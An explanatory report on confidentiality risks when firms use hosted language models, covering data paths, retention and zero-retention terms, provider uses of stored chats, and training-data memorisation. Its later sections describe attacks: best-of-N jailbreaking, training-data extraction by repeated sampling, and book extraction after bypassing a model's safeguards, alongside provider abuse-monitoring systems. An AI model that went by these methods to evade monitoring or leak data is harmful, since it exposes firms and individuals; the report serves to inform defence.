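# Confidentiality risks when enterprises use hosted language models: stored conversations, leaks, delayed adoption and private alternatives

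## How a company's text reaches a hosted model and where copies are made

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes replies to the text it receives. Companies use LLMs to summarise contracts, write software, answer customers and search their own files. The strongest models need specialised hardware, and their makers often do not release them for others to run, so firms usually rent access through a hosted LLM service, which runs the model on a supplier's computers and lets customers reach it over the internet.

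A hosted model runs on another company's machines, so an employee who wants it to summarise a draft merger agreement has to send the agreement to that company. In *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Barbera (2025) calls this arrangement "LLM as a Service" and distinguishes it from two others, in which an organisation adapts a ready-made model on a platform of its choice, or builds and runs its own. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published the report, which does not necessarily reflect the board's views.

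### Four ways of using a hosted model

With a consumer chat account, an employee signs up to a service such as ChatGPT or Claude as a private individual and types into a browser or phone app. The employer is not a party to the agreement and may not know that the account exists. An enterprise chat account looks much the same to the employee, but the firm signs the contract and manages the users. The firm may also be able to control how long the provider keeps its data. OpenAI allows this for qualifying organisations, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*.

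With an application programming interface (API), the firm's own software sends text to the provider and receives text back, and the firm's programmers decide what goes into each request. In the fourth arrangement, the model is built into other software. Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Word, Excel and Outlook, and Notion AI works inside Notion, an online workspace for notes and documents. The firm's contract is with the software company, which may rent the model from another company, and employees may never learn which model they used.

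The same program can fall under different terms depending on which account the user logs in with. Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, is an example. Under Anthropic's *Data usage* policy, people on consumer plans choose whether their sessions may train future models, while commercial customers' code and prompts are not used for training unless the customer opts in. An engineer who logs in with a personal account therefore sends company code under the consumer terms.

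A company that buys access to a model from one provider may have its text processed on another provider's machines. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own data centres for customers of Foundry, its platform for AI models, and says that customers' prompts are not available to OpenAI. But when Claude Code uses Foundry, the requests go to Anthropic's infrastructure.

### The path of one request

Suppose a buyer at a mining company attaches a supply contract to a chat and asks which clauses allow early termination. The text starts on the buyer's device, where a copy can be saved before anything is sent. Claude Code, for example, saves session transcripts as unencrypted text on the user's computer, for 30 days by default. Only the operating system's file permissions protect them, and Anthropic warns that if a command prints a password during the session, the password is saved in the transcript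 too.

Next the application assembles the prompt, which is everything sent to the model in one request. The prompt includes the question, the contract, any earlier turns of the conversation, and instructions that the user does not see. Often it also includes passages the application retrieved from the firm's documents, so an employee may send text from files they never opened. The report for the EDPB warns that applications may keep the queries and retrieved documents in insecure logs or caches, and that an outside search service may also keep the queries.

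The application usually saves a chat history so that the user can return to it. Microsoft 365 Copilot keeps prompts and answers in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, where the employer's investigators and lawyers can search them, according to *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (2026) by davidrobbins, a Microsoft employee. Copilot stores facts about the user, called "memories", in a separate place, and deleting a conversation does not delete a memory derived from it. Microsoft says that closing a chat generally hides the messages without removing them.

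The application sends the request to an inference provider, the company whose machines run the model and return its answers. This may not be the company that made the model. Some applications use a router, a service that accepts requests through one interface and passes each to one of many inference providers. OpenRouter, one such service, tells customers that their prompts pass through "multiple touchpoints". It does not ordinarily store prompts or answers, with exceptions for illegal content and for some models under abuse controls. If a customer switches on logging, the customer's administrators can read everything logged for the organisation. OpenRouter also sorts a small sample of prompts into categories and records metadata, such as length and response time, for every request. Each inference provider it uses has its own retention policy.

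OpenAI encrypts customers' content in transit and in storage, including between itself and its service providers. But some machine has to decrypt the text before a model can process it, and that machine may belong to a sub-processor, a supplier that handles data for the company the customer signed a contract with. OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests to its regional addresses in the United States and Europe.

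The inference provider may make more copies of the text. Its engineers may keep request logs, which record each prompt and answer, to find errors and weak responses. Most providers also monitor for abuse, using software or people to check prompts and answers for forbidden uses. By default, OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs for all use of its API, and these can contain the prompt, the answer and the results of automated classifiers. Microsoft's software looks for signs of misuse and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and answers. An AI model reviews the sample first, and authorised employees may then read it from a store kept for human review.

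OpenAI uses the term "application state" for a different group of copies, those that a feature needs to work, such as uploaded files, searchable document indexes and saved conversations. This group also includes caches. When many requests begin with the same long text, a provider can save the model's intermediate calculations on that text instead of repeating them. OpenAI may store these calculations, encrypted, for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model. They are arrays of numbers that nobody could read as text, but they are derived from the prompt.

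Microsoft describes its hosted models as stateless, meaning that they store neither the prompt nor the answer when they respond to a request. The buyer's contract could enter a model's parameters only if someone later trained the model on a stored copy.

The answer returns along the same path, and any system that recorded the question can record the answer too. A good summary of the termination clauses is about as sensitive as the clauses themselves. Some models also call outside tools while composing an answer, for instance to search a database. Anything sent to a third party's tool falls under that party's storage rules.

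Several copies arise beside this path:

- Feedback. When a Claude Code user runs the feedback command, Anthropic receives the full conversation history, code included.
- Test samples. Developers collect real exchanges to check whether a new version of an application answers as well as the old one. Microsoft offers a feature that builds such collections from live traffic. Under Google's *Data logging and sharing* terms, request logs normally expire, but logs that a customer moves into a dataset have no set expiry.
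- Analytics. Companies measure how people use their sites, often through a supplier. In November 2025 an attacker exported data identifying some OpenAI API customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company. The data included no chats or API requests.
- Backups. Spare copies let a service recover from a failure, and they can outlast the original. The entry for ChatGPT in Slack's app directory describes deletion in two stages: the text leaves "active systems" first, and permanent deletion typically follows within about 30 days, unless legal or security reasons require longer storage.

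### One contract over 20 turns

A stateless model has no record of earlier turns, so the application keeps a chat continuous by sending the whole conversation again with each new message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes this as the ordinary method.

Suppose the buyer attaches a 10,000-word contract at turn 1 of a 20-turn conversation, with 50-word questions and 300-word answers. Each request contains the contract, all earlier questions and answers, and the new question, so request *k* contains 10,000 + 50*k* + 300(*k* − 1) words. The 20 requests total 267,500 words, although the conversation is only 17,000 words long. The contract accounts for 200,000 of the words sent because it crosses the network 20 times.

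The number of copies that remain after the contract is sent 20 times depends on what each system along the way stores, and a provider that stores nothing may end with none. But each transmission is another chance for the contract to be stored or sent elsewhere. If abuse monitoring flags the request at turn 17 because of something the buyer typed in that turn, the flagged request also contains the contract from turn 1. If a router sends turn 12 to a different inference provider, that provider receives the contract too.

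Some interfaces avoid resending the conversation by storing it on the provider's computers. The application sends only the new message and an identifier, and the provider looks up the rest. OpenAI saves responses by default in the interface it recommends for this purpose, and so does Google in its Interactions API. Developers can switch storage off at both companies, but at Google they then cannot continue a conversation by identifier or run long tasks in the background. Anthropic's trial version deletes a conversation within an hour of its last use, while OpenAI's conversation objects have no automatic expiry.

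In *Interactions API*, Google employees Çevik and Schmid announced that the interface of that name had become the company's primary one for its Gemini models. The industry blog API Evangelist (June 2026) described the change as a move from a conversation "you own and replay" to one held by Google. A firm that resends the conversation at each turn has to keep the history itself, so the choice of method is partly a choice of who stores the lasting copy. OpenAI charges for all the earlier text at every turn under either method, so its bills don't show which one an application uses.

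### Secrets, personal data and possible readers

For a firm, confidentiality concerns information it wants or is obliged to keep secret, such as a bid price, source code or the assay results from a drilling campaign. Personal privacy concerns information about people, and data protection law governs much of it. A payroll file involves both, but drilling results usually contain no personal data.

The report for the EDPB deals with personal data, and its remedies include anonymisation and filters that remove identifying details. These measures can protect an employee named in a prompt, but they do little for an ore-grade estimate, because the number itself is confidential. Firms also hold other people's secrets under contract and may have no right to share them. Microsoft acknowledges this in its rules on abuse monitoring, which let some customers apply for an exemption from human review because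 they "don't have the right to permit" Microsoft to store and read their prompts.

Who might read a copy depends on where it is stored. The provider's staff may read it when they review flagged text or investigate a fault. Microsoft limits its reviewers to text that its monitoring has flagged or that is part of a suspicious pattern, and requires a manager's approval for access. Suppliers may have access to the text they host or process for the provider. Other customers should never see it, and Microsoft commits to this, but a software fault or weak access controls can show one customer's text to another. Attackers look for any of these copies, including the transcript on the employee's laptop.

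Courts can order a firm or its provider to produce stored conversations, and a legal hold on a mailbox suspends permanent deletion of the Copilot messages in it. Governments can also demand text under their own powers, and some material is reported without a demand, as when OpenRouter reports suspected child abuse images. The firm's own administrators can also read conversations, which matters when these mention a planned takeover or redundancy that most of the firm does not know about.

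Most exposures require three conditions: a copy of the text exists, someone can reach it, and the text either can be traced to the firm or does damage even if it can't. An incident in the autumn of 2026 at Fireworks AI, an inference provider that Notion used, met all three. Fireworks had agreed not to retain Notion's data, but Notion found that copies remained, according to *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026). *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that attackers broke into Fireworks twice in October, once through a cloud company that hosted its development machines.

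The third condition was the least clear. Notion reported in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) that, for the vast majority of affected workspaces, the chat transcripts carried no label showing who wrote them or where they came from. It still advised affected customers to treat the text as exposed and to replace any passwords or access keys they had pasted into a chat. Some text is risky even without a label. An access key may work for anyone who finds it, and a competitor can use the map coordinates in a drilling report to identify the licence holder.

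## What providers store, for how long, and what zero data retention promises

A provider might keep the contract that the mining company's buyer attached to a chat for a few seconds, 30 days or several years, depending on which account the buyer used, which features the software uses and, since June 2026, which model was chosen.

### Why providers store conversations

Providers store prompts and answers after delivery, a practice called retention, most obviously so that users can reopen old chats. Some other features also need storage. Anthropic keeps batch jobs, which it processes in the background, for 29 days, according to its *API and data retention*. Engineers also use stored text to trace faults. OpenAI lists engineering support among the reasons its staff may open API data, according to a passage copied in July 2026 by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms.

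Abuse monitoring requires stored requests because some misuse is visible only across many of them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. "Covered Models" is the company's name for its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and for later ones of similar ability. Monitoring also gives customers some protection. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that thieves have used business customers' stolen credentials, and that this is hard to detect without watching for abnormal traffic.

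Providers also keep some data for legal reasons. They must report apparent child sexual abuse images, and OpenAI keeps flagged images for that purpose. A court can also order a provider not to delete data, as one did with OpenAI in 2025.

### Default periods

The table gives the main terms for 2026. The terms for chat products come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* (for consumers) and *How long do you store my organization's data?*. The rest come mostly from the companies' technical documentation.

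| Provider | Account | Default storage | What the customer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, personal plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Delete chats, or use temporary chats, which OpenAI may keep for up to 30 days |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | Until a user or the workspace's policy deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | The firm sets the period |
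| OpenAI | API | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days; files and conversation objects until the customer deletes them | Approved customers can keep their content out of the logs |
| Anthropic | Claude Free, Pro and Max | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to five years in training systems if the user allows training | Delete chats, or switch training off |
| Anthropic | Claude Enterprise | Indefinitely | Administrators can set a period |
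| Anthropic | API | Up to 30 days | Approved customers can have zero data retention on most models |
| Microsoft | Foundry API | Text selected for human review; files and saved histories until the customer deletes them | Approved customers can switch off storage for human review |
| Amazon, Google | Claude on Amazon Bedrock or on Google-managed Google Cloud | The cloud company's terms; Anthropic requires 30 days for Covered Models | The cloud company's settings |

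The 30-day period starts at different times in different rows. For an API, it starts when the request arrives, but for a chat product it starts only when someone deletes the conversation, so an employee who never deletes anything leaves a complete record. According to OpenAI's entry in Slack's app directory, a workspace's administrators cannot set a retention period shorter than 90 days.

Anthropic's pages are not quite consistent about how long it keeps API data. In its technical documentation, Anthropic writes that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for Covered Models. But for standard retention periods, the same documentation refers customers to the policy for organisations, in which Anthropic commits only to deleting text within 30 days. A firm without a written agreement should probably plan for 30 days of retention.

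Microsoft stores prompts sent to OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud, for up to 30 days, according to an answer on the support forum Microsoft Q&A (2025). This figure is old, but it is the best available. Microsoft stores the text in the region the customer chose, even under its "Global" option, which lets machines in other countries process it.

Amazon's cloud, AWS, and Google Cloud each offer Claude in two forms with similar names. The forms differ in which company is the data processor, meaning the company that handles the text on the customer's behalf. Anthropic is the processor for Claude Platform on AWS, while Amazon is the processor for Amazon Bedrock. Google Cloud likewise has one version managed by Anthropic and one managed by Google, and the managing company is the processor. A retention agreement with Anthropic therefore doesn't determine what happens to text sent through Bedrock,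 so the firm has to check Amazon's own terms and settings.

### Who may open the stored text

OpenAI limits access to API data to authorised employees and specialised outside contractors. The employees may need it for engineering support, abuse investigations or legal compliance. Access to ChatGPT Enterprise conversations is more restricted. According to Usercentrics, which sells privacy software, OpenAI staff may open them only to resolve incidents, recover a conversation with the user's explicit permission, or comply with the law.

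Microsoft may add human review when automated review gives too uncertain a result or is unavailable. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the human reviewers also work there.

Anthropic says that by default none of its personnel can read the conversations it keeps under the 30-day rule for Covered Models. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for instance after an automated system flags one, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. These restrictions are useful, but they apply only to the company's own staff and would not stop an attacker who found another way to reach the stored conversations.

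ConductAtlas recorded a change to OpenAI's enterprise privacy terms on 28 May 2026 that allows an employer's workspace administrators to view, export and delete users' conversations and decide how long to keep them. Under the earlier wording, only the users could view their own conversations.

### Text that outlasts the default

If Anthropic's automated systems flag a consumer or business chat as breaking its usage policy, the company may keep the prompts and answers for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. It keeps feedback for five years, so an employee who clicks thumbs-down on a bad contract summary can make Anthropic keep the conversation much longer than it otherwise would.

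OpenAI may keep API logs for longer than 30 days, with no fixed limit, where the law requires it or where this is "reasonably necessary" to protect its services or any third party from harm. The May 2026 change added similar wording to its enterprise terms, which had previously allowed longer storage only for legal reasons. OpenAI's promise to delete ChatGPT chats also excludes those it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account.

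Deleting a chat can leave copies in other parts of the product. For example, a file saved to ChatGPT's Library remains after the user deletes the chat that produced it. If the user then deletes the file, OpenAI's backups may keep it for up to 30 more days.

Anthropic's Compliance API gives firms access to records of how their employees use its products. For this purpose, Anthropic stores transcripts of sessions run on employees' own machines, such as those in Claude Code, for six years unless the firm sets a shorter period. An administrator who has read only about the 30-day API limit could easily miss this.

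### Anthropic's change for consumers in 2025

On 28 August 2025, Anthropic changed its terms for personal plans. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) asked users to choose whether Anthropic could use their chats and coding sessions to train future models. For those who agreed, the storage period rose from 30 days to five years. Existing users had until 8 October to decide, after which they could not continue using Claude until they chose.

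Anthropic said it wanted the data to better detect harmful content, with fewer false alarms, and to improve its models' skills in coding, analysis and reasoning. It said the longer retention period would support model development and safety improvements. It also noted that users could change the setting at any time.

Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model*, described the same change less favourably. Wheeler works for Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to online terms. Anthropic had previously trained on this data only if a user switched the setting on, but the new terms let it do so unless the user switched it off. Both accounts are accurate. Users did get a choice, but those who clicked through without reading were now more likely to share their data.

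The five-year retention period applies only to chats that a user starts or resumes after allowing training. Anthropic says in its current terms that it stores this data in de-identified form, but de-identification does little to protect confidential content such as a bid price.

The change did not apply to commercial customers, including those using Claude for Work, Anthropic's government and education products, or the API, whether directly or through Amazon and Google. The five-year retention period affects a firm's documents mainly when employees paste them into personal accounts.

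### How much text is in store

If a firm sends *V* prompts a day and the provider keeps each one for *T* days, the number in store at any moment settles at

*S* = *V* × *T*.

If a provider deletes each prompt after *T* days, the number stored grows for the first *T* days and then levels off, because each day's deletions balance the day's arrivals. A firm that sends 10,000 prompts a day will then have 300,000 in store under a 30-day limit, 900,000 under a 90-day limit, and about 18 million under a five-year limit. With no limit, the store grows by 3.65 million prompts every year.

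Prompts in a long chat overlap heavily, so the number of stored prompts overstates how much a thief would learn. In the 20-turn conversation about the supply contract, the average prompt was 13,375 words. If all 300,000 stored prompts came from conversations like that one, they would contain about 4 billion words, but only around 250 million after removing repeated text.

The retention period determines how far back a breach can reach. Someone who copies the whole store in one night gets *V* × *T* prompts, where *V* is the number of prompts sent per day and *T* is the retention period in days. Extending retention from 30 days to five years therefore exposes about 61 times as many prompts. An intruder who also reads new traffic for *d* days gets *V* × (*T* + *d*). At 10,000 prompts a day with 30-day retention, a 10-day intrusion exposes 400,000 prompts. Storing nothing protects the earlier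 prompts, but the intruder could still get the 100,000 sent during the intrusion if they can read requests as the machines process them, which takes a different kind of access from copying a database.

If a zero data retention agreement has exceptions, the provider may still store some prompts. Suppose its software flags one prompt in 1,000 and it keeps flagged prompts for two years. A customer sending 10,000 prompts a day would have 7,300 prompts in storage after two years, even if the provider deleted all the others immediately.

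However, the harm isn't proportional to the number of prompts. A takeover plan loses most of its value to a thief once the firm announces the deal. But a survey of an ore body can stay valuable for decades, so old prompts may matter as much as new ones for a firm with that kind of data.

### What zero data retention means

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider keeps neither the prompt nor the response after answering. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that the company does not retain eligible API customers' prompts or responses "after a request is processed". Anthropic says it does not store them "at rest", meaning on a disk or other lasting storage, after it has returned the response. Neither promise rules out copies in working memory, which a model needs to answer.

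OpenAI must approve each customer before it can use zero data retention (ZDR), and the customer must accept extra requirements, including responsibility for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies. Anthropic also approves customers individually and enables ZDR for one organisation at a time. If a firm opens a second organisation under the same account, perhaps for a subsidiary, that organisation starts without ZDR.

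OpenAI offers a weaker option than zero data retention, called Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps the customer's content out of the abuse logs but lets features that save text keep saving it. Zero data retention also keeps content out of the logs, and it overrides the setting that lets programmers store responses on the main interfaces. Microsoft's nearest equivalent, also called modified abuse monitoring, stops storing content for human review but still reviews each request automatically as it passes through. If Microsoft finds signs of severe or repeated abuse this way, it may limit the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again.

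Zero data retention (ZDR) is both a contractual promise and a technical setting, and having one in place doesn't guarantee that data isn't kept. OpenAI lets administrators turn ZDR off for a single project, so a firm can have an agreement in place while one team's traffic is logged. A copy of the data can also remain in the provider's systems when the customer's settings show that ZDR is on, as Notion found with Fireworks AI.

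### What zero data retention leaves out

The agreement covers particular features. Anything whose purpose is to store text generally falls outside it:

- Stored files. Both companies exclude their file services. OpenAI also excludes vector stores, which are searchable indexes of a customer's documents.
- Conversation state on the provider's side. OpenAI excludes its conversation objects, and Anthropic excludes its managed agents, whose transcripts persist until the customer deletes them.
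- Delayed and repeated work. Batch jobs are outside ZDR at both companies, and so is fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a customer's own data, at OpenAI.
- Some tools. Anthropic's code execution tool can keep data for up to 30 days. Recent versions of its web search tool run code to filter their results, so they fall outside ZDR unless a programmer switches the filtering off.

Most requests that use a feature excluded from zero data retention (ZDR) will still go through. Anthropic tells customers not to rely on the API to block excluded features, and OpenAI warns that these features may store text even with ZDR enabled. By contrast, under Anthropic's arrangement for American health data, the API rejects most requests that use a feature the arrangement doesn't cover. Under ZDR, a programmer who adds file uploads to an internal tool can take the firm's documents outside the agreement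 without seeing an error.

The chat products are a larger gap for many firms. Anthropic's zero data retention does not cover the ordinary Claude Team and Enterprise interfaces or Claude for Excel. Claude Code on an Enterprise plan has a separate version of zero data retention, which Anthropic must enable for each qualifying account. A firm may therefore tell its board it has "zero retention" while its lawyers' and buyers' chats are stored under the ordinary retention terms.

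Providers still store some data from features covered by zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI can still cache encrypted calculations for 24 hours, and images that may show child abuse go to manual review. Anthropic keeps the results from its safety classifiers. It may also keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years, with or without ZDR. Customers can't be sure in advance what the software will flag. For example, it could plausibly flag a mining firm's questions about blasting explosives.

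### New models and customer-held storage

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for Covered Models on every platform that offers them. Firms with zero data retention could keep it for older models, and could turn on retention in a separate workspace to use the new ones. The change made the strongest models hard to use for any bank or law firm that had promised clients their data would not be stored outside the firm.

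OpenAI responded on 19 August with a preview of Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts it with Anthropic's rule requiring data logs. In OpenAI's system, automated tools look for patterns across related requests while the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI receives only a signal giving the type of risk and its severity. In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which the text used for monitoring can be stored in the customer's own cloud account and encrypted with the customer's keys. Flags go to the customer's staff, and Anthropic's employees need not review anything. By December Anthropic listed this as a second form of zero data retention (ZDR) and called the original "Legacy ZDR".

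These systems have changed what "zero" data retention means. According to Anthropic's documentation, "not stored" now means not stored by Anthropic. The customer's own account holds a copy, which the customer pays the cloud company to keep. This benefits a firm that trusts its own security more than the provider's, but the firm must now protect a store of its employees' prompts, which a thief can steal or a court can order it to produce.

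OpenAI has also reserved the right to withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) from specific customers for specific models, after written notice. Under one form of withdrawal, it keeps the customer's text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes the text from human review unless the law requires such review. Under another, meant for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep flagged text and have people read it. A firm that builds a product on ZDR should therefore check whether its contract covers what happens when a model is no longer eligible for ZDR.

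### What a customer can check

Customers can check their retention settings. OpenAI shows approved organisations a Data Retention tab, and Anthropic shows the retention period in its privacy controls. In Microsoft's portal, the technical description of the customer's resource lists "ContentLogging" as "false" when storage for abuse monitoring is off. If the entry is missing, that storage is on.

Programmers can use the API to request an earlier response by its identifier. A failed request suggests that the retrieval feature has no copy, but copies may remain in error logs, in backups or on a supplier's machines, which customers cannot inspect.

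Outside audits fill part of this gap. OpenAI reports that a SOC 2 audit confirmed its security and confidentiality controls. In a SOC 2 audit, an independent accountant checks a company's controls, such as its rules for granting staff access to customer data, against published criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months, which the auditor checks by testing samples. ISO 27001, another common certificate, covers how a company manages information security as a whole.

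Neither kind of audit traces one customer's prompts through every log to confirm that they are gone. A company can pass whether it keeps data for 30 days or five years, as long as it protects the data in the way it has described. Buyers who depend on ZDR can ask for the full SOC 2 report, usually under a confidentiality agreement, and check whether the auditor tested the deletion and ZDR controls and whether the report covers the suppliers that process the text.

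## What providers do with stored conversations

Providers use stored conversations to train models, study how people use their products, investigate abuse and defend themselves in court. A contract may rule out one of these uses and still allow the others.

### Training and human rating

OpenAI told Canadian regulators that it had used some users' conversations to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The models had first learned to predict the next fragment of text during pre-training, and more than 99% of that text came from publicly accessible websites. Fine-tuning then adjusted their behaviour with a smaller set of examples. Before using the conversations, OpenAI separated them from users' accounts and ran another company's filter over them to remove certain identifying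 details. It now uses its own filter.

OpenAI may use consumers' chats to improve its models unless they opt out, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on business customers' text by default. OpenAI has applied this policy to its API since March 2023.

People read some consumer conversations. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, citing leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts and rate the replies. The contractors sometimes see the whole conversation. They check whether each reply answers the question and look for faults of style such as flattery, condescension and too many emojis.

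The contractors who reportedly read ChatGPT conversations do not see usernames, but a summary of the user's "memories" can appear above the prompt. This summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and roughly where they live (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). OpenAI first runs a filter to remove personal details, but warns in its documentation that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when a text has little context.

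A filter that removed every personal detail would still leave a tender price or an ore grade in the text. If the summary also mentions copper exploration in a particular district, a reviewer who knows the industry might guess the company.

Other providers use human readers too. Anthropic told Cox that it uses human review to improve its models. Constantin adds that this applies to users who have switched the setting on, and that Anthropic removes account identifiers first. Google tells users in Gemini that people review some saved chats. Meta told Fortune (2025) that contractors on its personalisation projects may see certain personal information. Two ChatGPT users have since filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that staff at outside companies review millions of conversations without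 users' consent.

### Analytics and published research

To learn what people ask about, product teams need the text itself or labels that software has derived from it. *State of AI* (2025), by Aubakirova and colleagues, reports that OpenRouter sorted a sample of about 0.25% of its prompts and answers by subject.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues, is OpenAI's largest published analysis. It covers about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts and excludes business accounts, people who had opted out of training, and users who gave their age as under 18. Software removed personal details, language models labelled the messages by topic and purpose, and the researchers worked from the labels without reading any messages. They checked the labelling against human judgements on a public collection of chats.

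By mid-2025, more than 70% of the personal-account messages in the study had nothing to do with work, but about 40% of the work-related messages were for writing. In about two thirds of all writing requests, the user supplied a text for ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change. Some of those texts were presumably employers' drafts.

Anthropic's system for this kind of research is called Clio. Tamkin and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, applied it to one million conversations from free and Pro accounts. It works in stages:

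1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, under instructions to omit identifying details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions.
3. A model gives each group a title and summary, again without private details.
4. Software discards groups that come from too few users or conversations, and a model checks the rest for anything identifying.

Analysts then see only the groups. They would probably see a category such as "drafting commercial contracts", but the fourth stage should remove one company's negotiation with one supplier. The protection depends partly on models omitting details as instructed, so the minimum group size is a useful second defence.

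Anthropic later extended this research to business traffic. In the *Anthropic Economic Index report* of September 2025, Appel and colleagues analysed one million transcripts from the company's API and found that 77% of business use was delegating tasks to the model with little back-and-forth. A default exclusion from training therefore does not keep a firm's text out of statistical research. To keep it out, the firm has to check for a separate contract term that rules out such research, or arrange for the provider not to store the text.

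### Abuse review

Abuse investigators often need the original wording, because a summary can remove the evidence. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 shows the detail they can recover. It describes a criminal who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, stealing data and demanding ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000.

The criminal also used Claude to analyse the victims' stolen financial records to decide how much to demand. Confidential figures therefore passed through Anthropic's systems from companies that may never have signed a contract with it, and those companies could not have prevented this with any retention setting.

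Customers with zero data retention avoid most human review of this kind. Project Lily is separate from OpenAI's safety work, according to Tech Times UK, so customers exempt from one may still be subject to the other.

### Defence in lawsuits and the alleged 78 million chats

In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to stop deleting ChatGPT conversations as part of news publishers' copyright case against the company. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI said it held the conversations in a separate system that only a small number of legal and security staff could open. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers using zero data retention.

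On 9 July 2026 the New York Times, the Daily News and others asked a federal judge to penalise OpenAI, accusing it of hiding evidence, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Relying on an OpenAI engineer's April testimony, they allege that the company already had a large collection of conversations for its own use.

Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, reports the publishers' allegation that OpenAI had gathered about 78 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations before the Times sued in late 2023, and used them internally to assess how far ChatGPT infringed other authors' rights. Soon after the lawsuit began, OpenAI allegedly also started using a Bloom filter to detect and record answers that reproduced existing text. The filter, part of a set of tools called Project Giraffe, is a compact index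 that lets software check quickly whether a passage probably belongs to a large collection.

The alleged collection matters to the case because OpenAI had argued that searching and preparing conversations would be burdensome and would threaten users' privacy. The publishers originally wanted 120 million chats. OpenAI offered 20 million and said that anonymising them would take about 12 weeks (The Decoder, 2025). *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (OpenAI, 2025) publicly objected to handing over even those 20 million. If the publishers are right, OpenAI had already prepared and studied almost four times that number.

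OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the accusations blatantly false and accused the Times of trying to invade the privacy of people with no connection to the case. His statement, as quoted by Сизов, does not address whether the collection existed. No ruling on the request for sanctions is public, and in early November the publishers were still awaiting a summary judgment decision in the main case, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

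The allegation concerns ChatGPT conversations, which public reports do not break down by account type. OpenAI's deletion promise does not cover de-identified chats, so a collection like the alleged one could contain a contract that an employee pasted into ChatGPT, even if the employee deleted the chat the same week.

### How training could reveal a secret

Training on a text adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, making it slightly more likely to produce that text. If the effect is strong enough, the model can reproduce the text, which researchers call memorisation. An attacker can try to extract memorised text by asking the model to continue the beginning of a passage, or by generating many outputs and searching them for memorised material.

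Suppose a passage consists of *k* tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time, and the model gives the correct token at position *i* a probability of *pᵢ*. The chance of producing the whole passage in one attempt is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₖ*,

and the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ.

If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, it has only about a 0.5% chance of producing the whole passage in one attempt, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a better than 99% chance of getting it at least once. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes et al., 2025) recommends measuring the risk over repeated attempts because a single attempt could easily miss the passage.

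In an early demonstration, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They used statistical tests to choose 1,800 that looked memorised and confirmed that 604 of these were training text. Of the 604, 78 contained contact details or the names of private individuals. Some of the random-looking strings they recovered each appeared in only one document, though at least ten times within it.

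Repetition in the training data is one of the strongest influences on memorisation. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues also found more memorisation in larger models and when the attacker supplied a longer stretch of the original text. Distinctive text can make an attack easier. A rare project code name may have appeared beside only one set of figures, so it gives the model a much more specific cue than "This agreement is made between", which begins thousands of documents.

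Some commercial models can be made to reproduce most of a famous book. Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four models the opening of the first Harry Potter novel and repeatedly asked for more. They recovered 95.8% of the book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 76.8% and 70.3% without a bypass, while GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%. Companies have since replaced these 2025 models.

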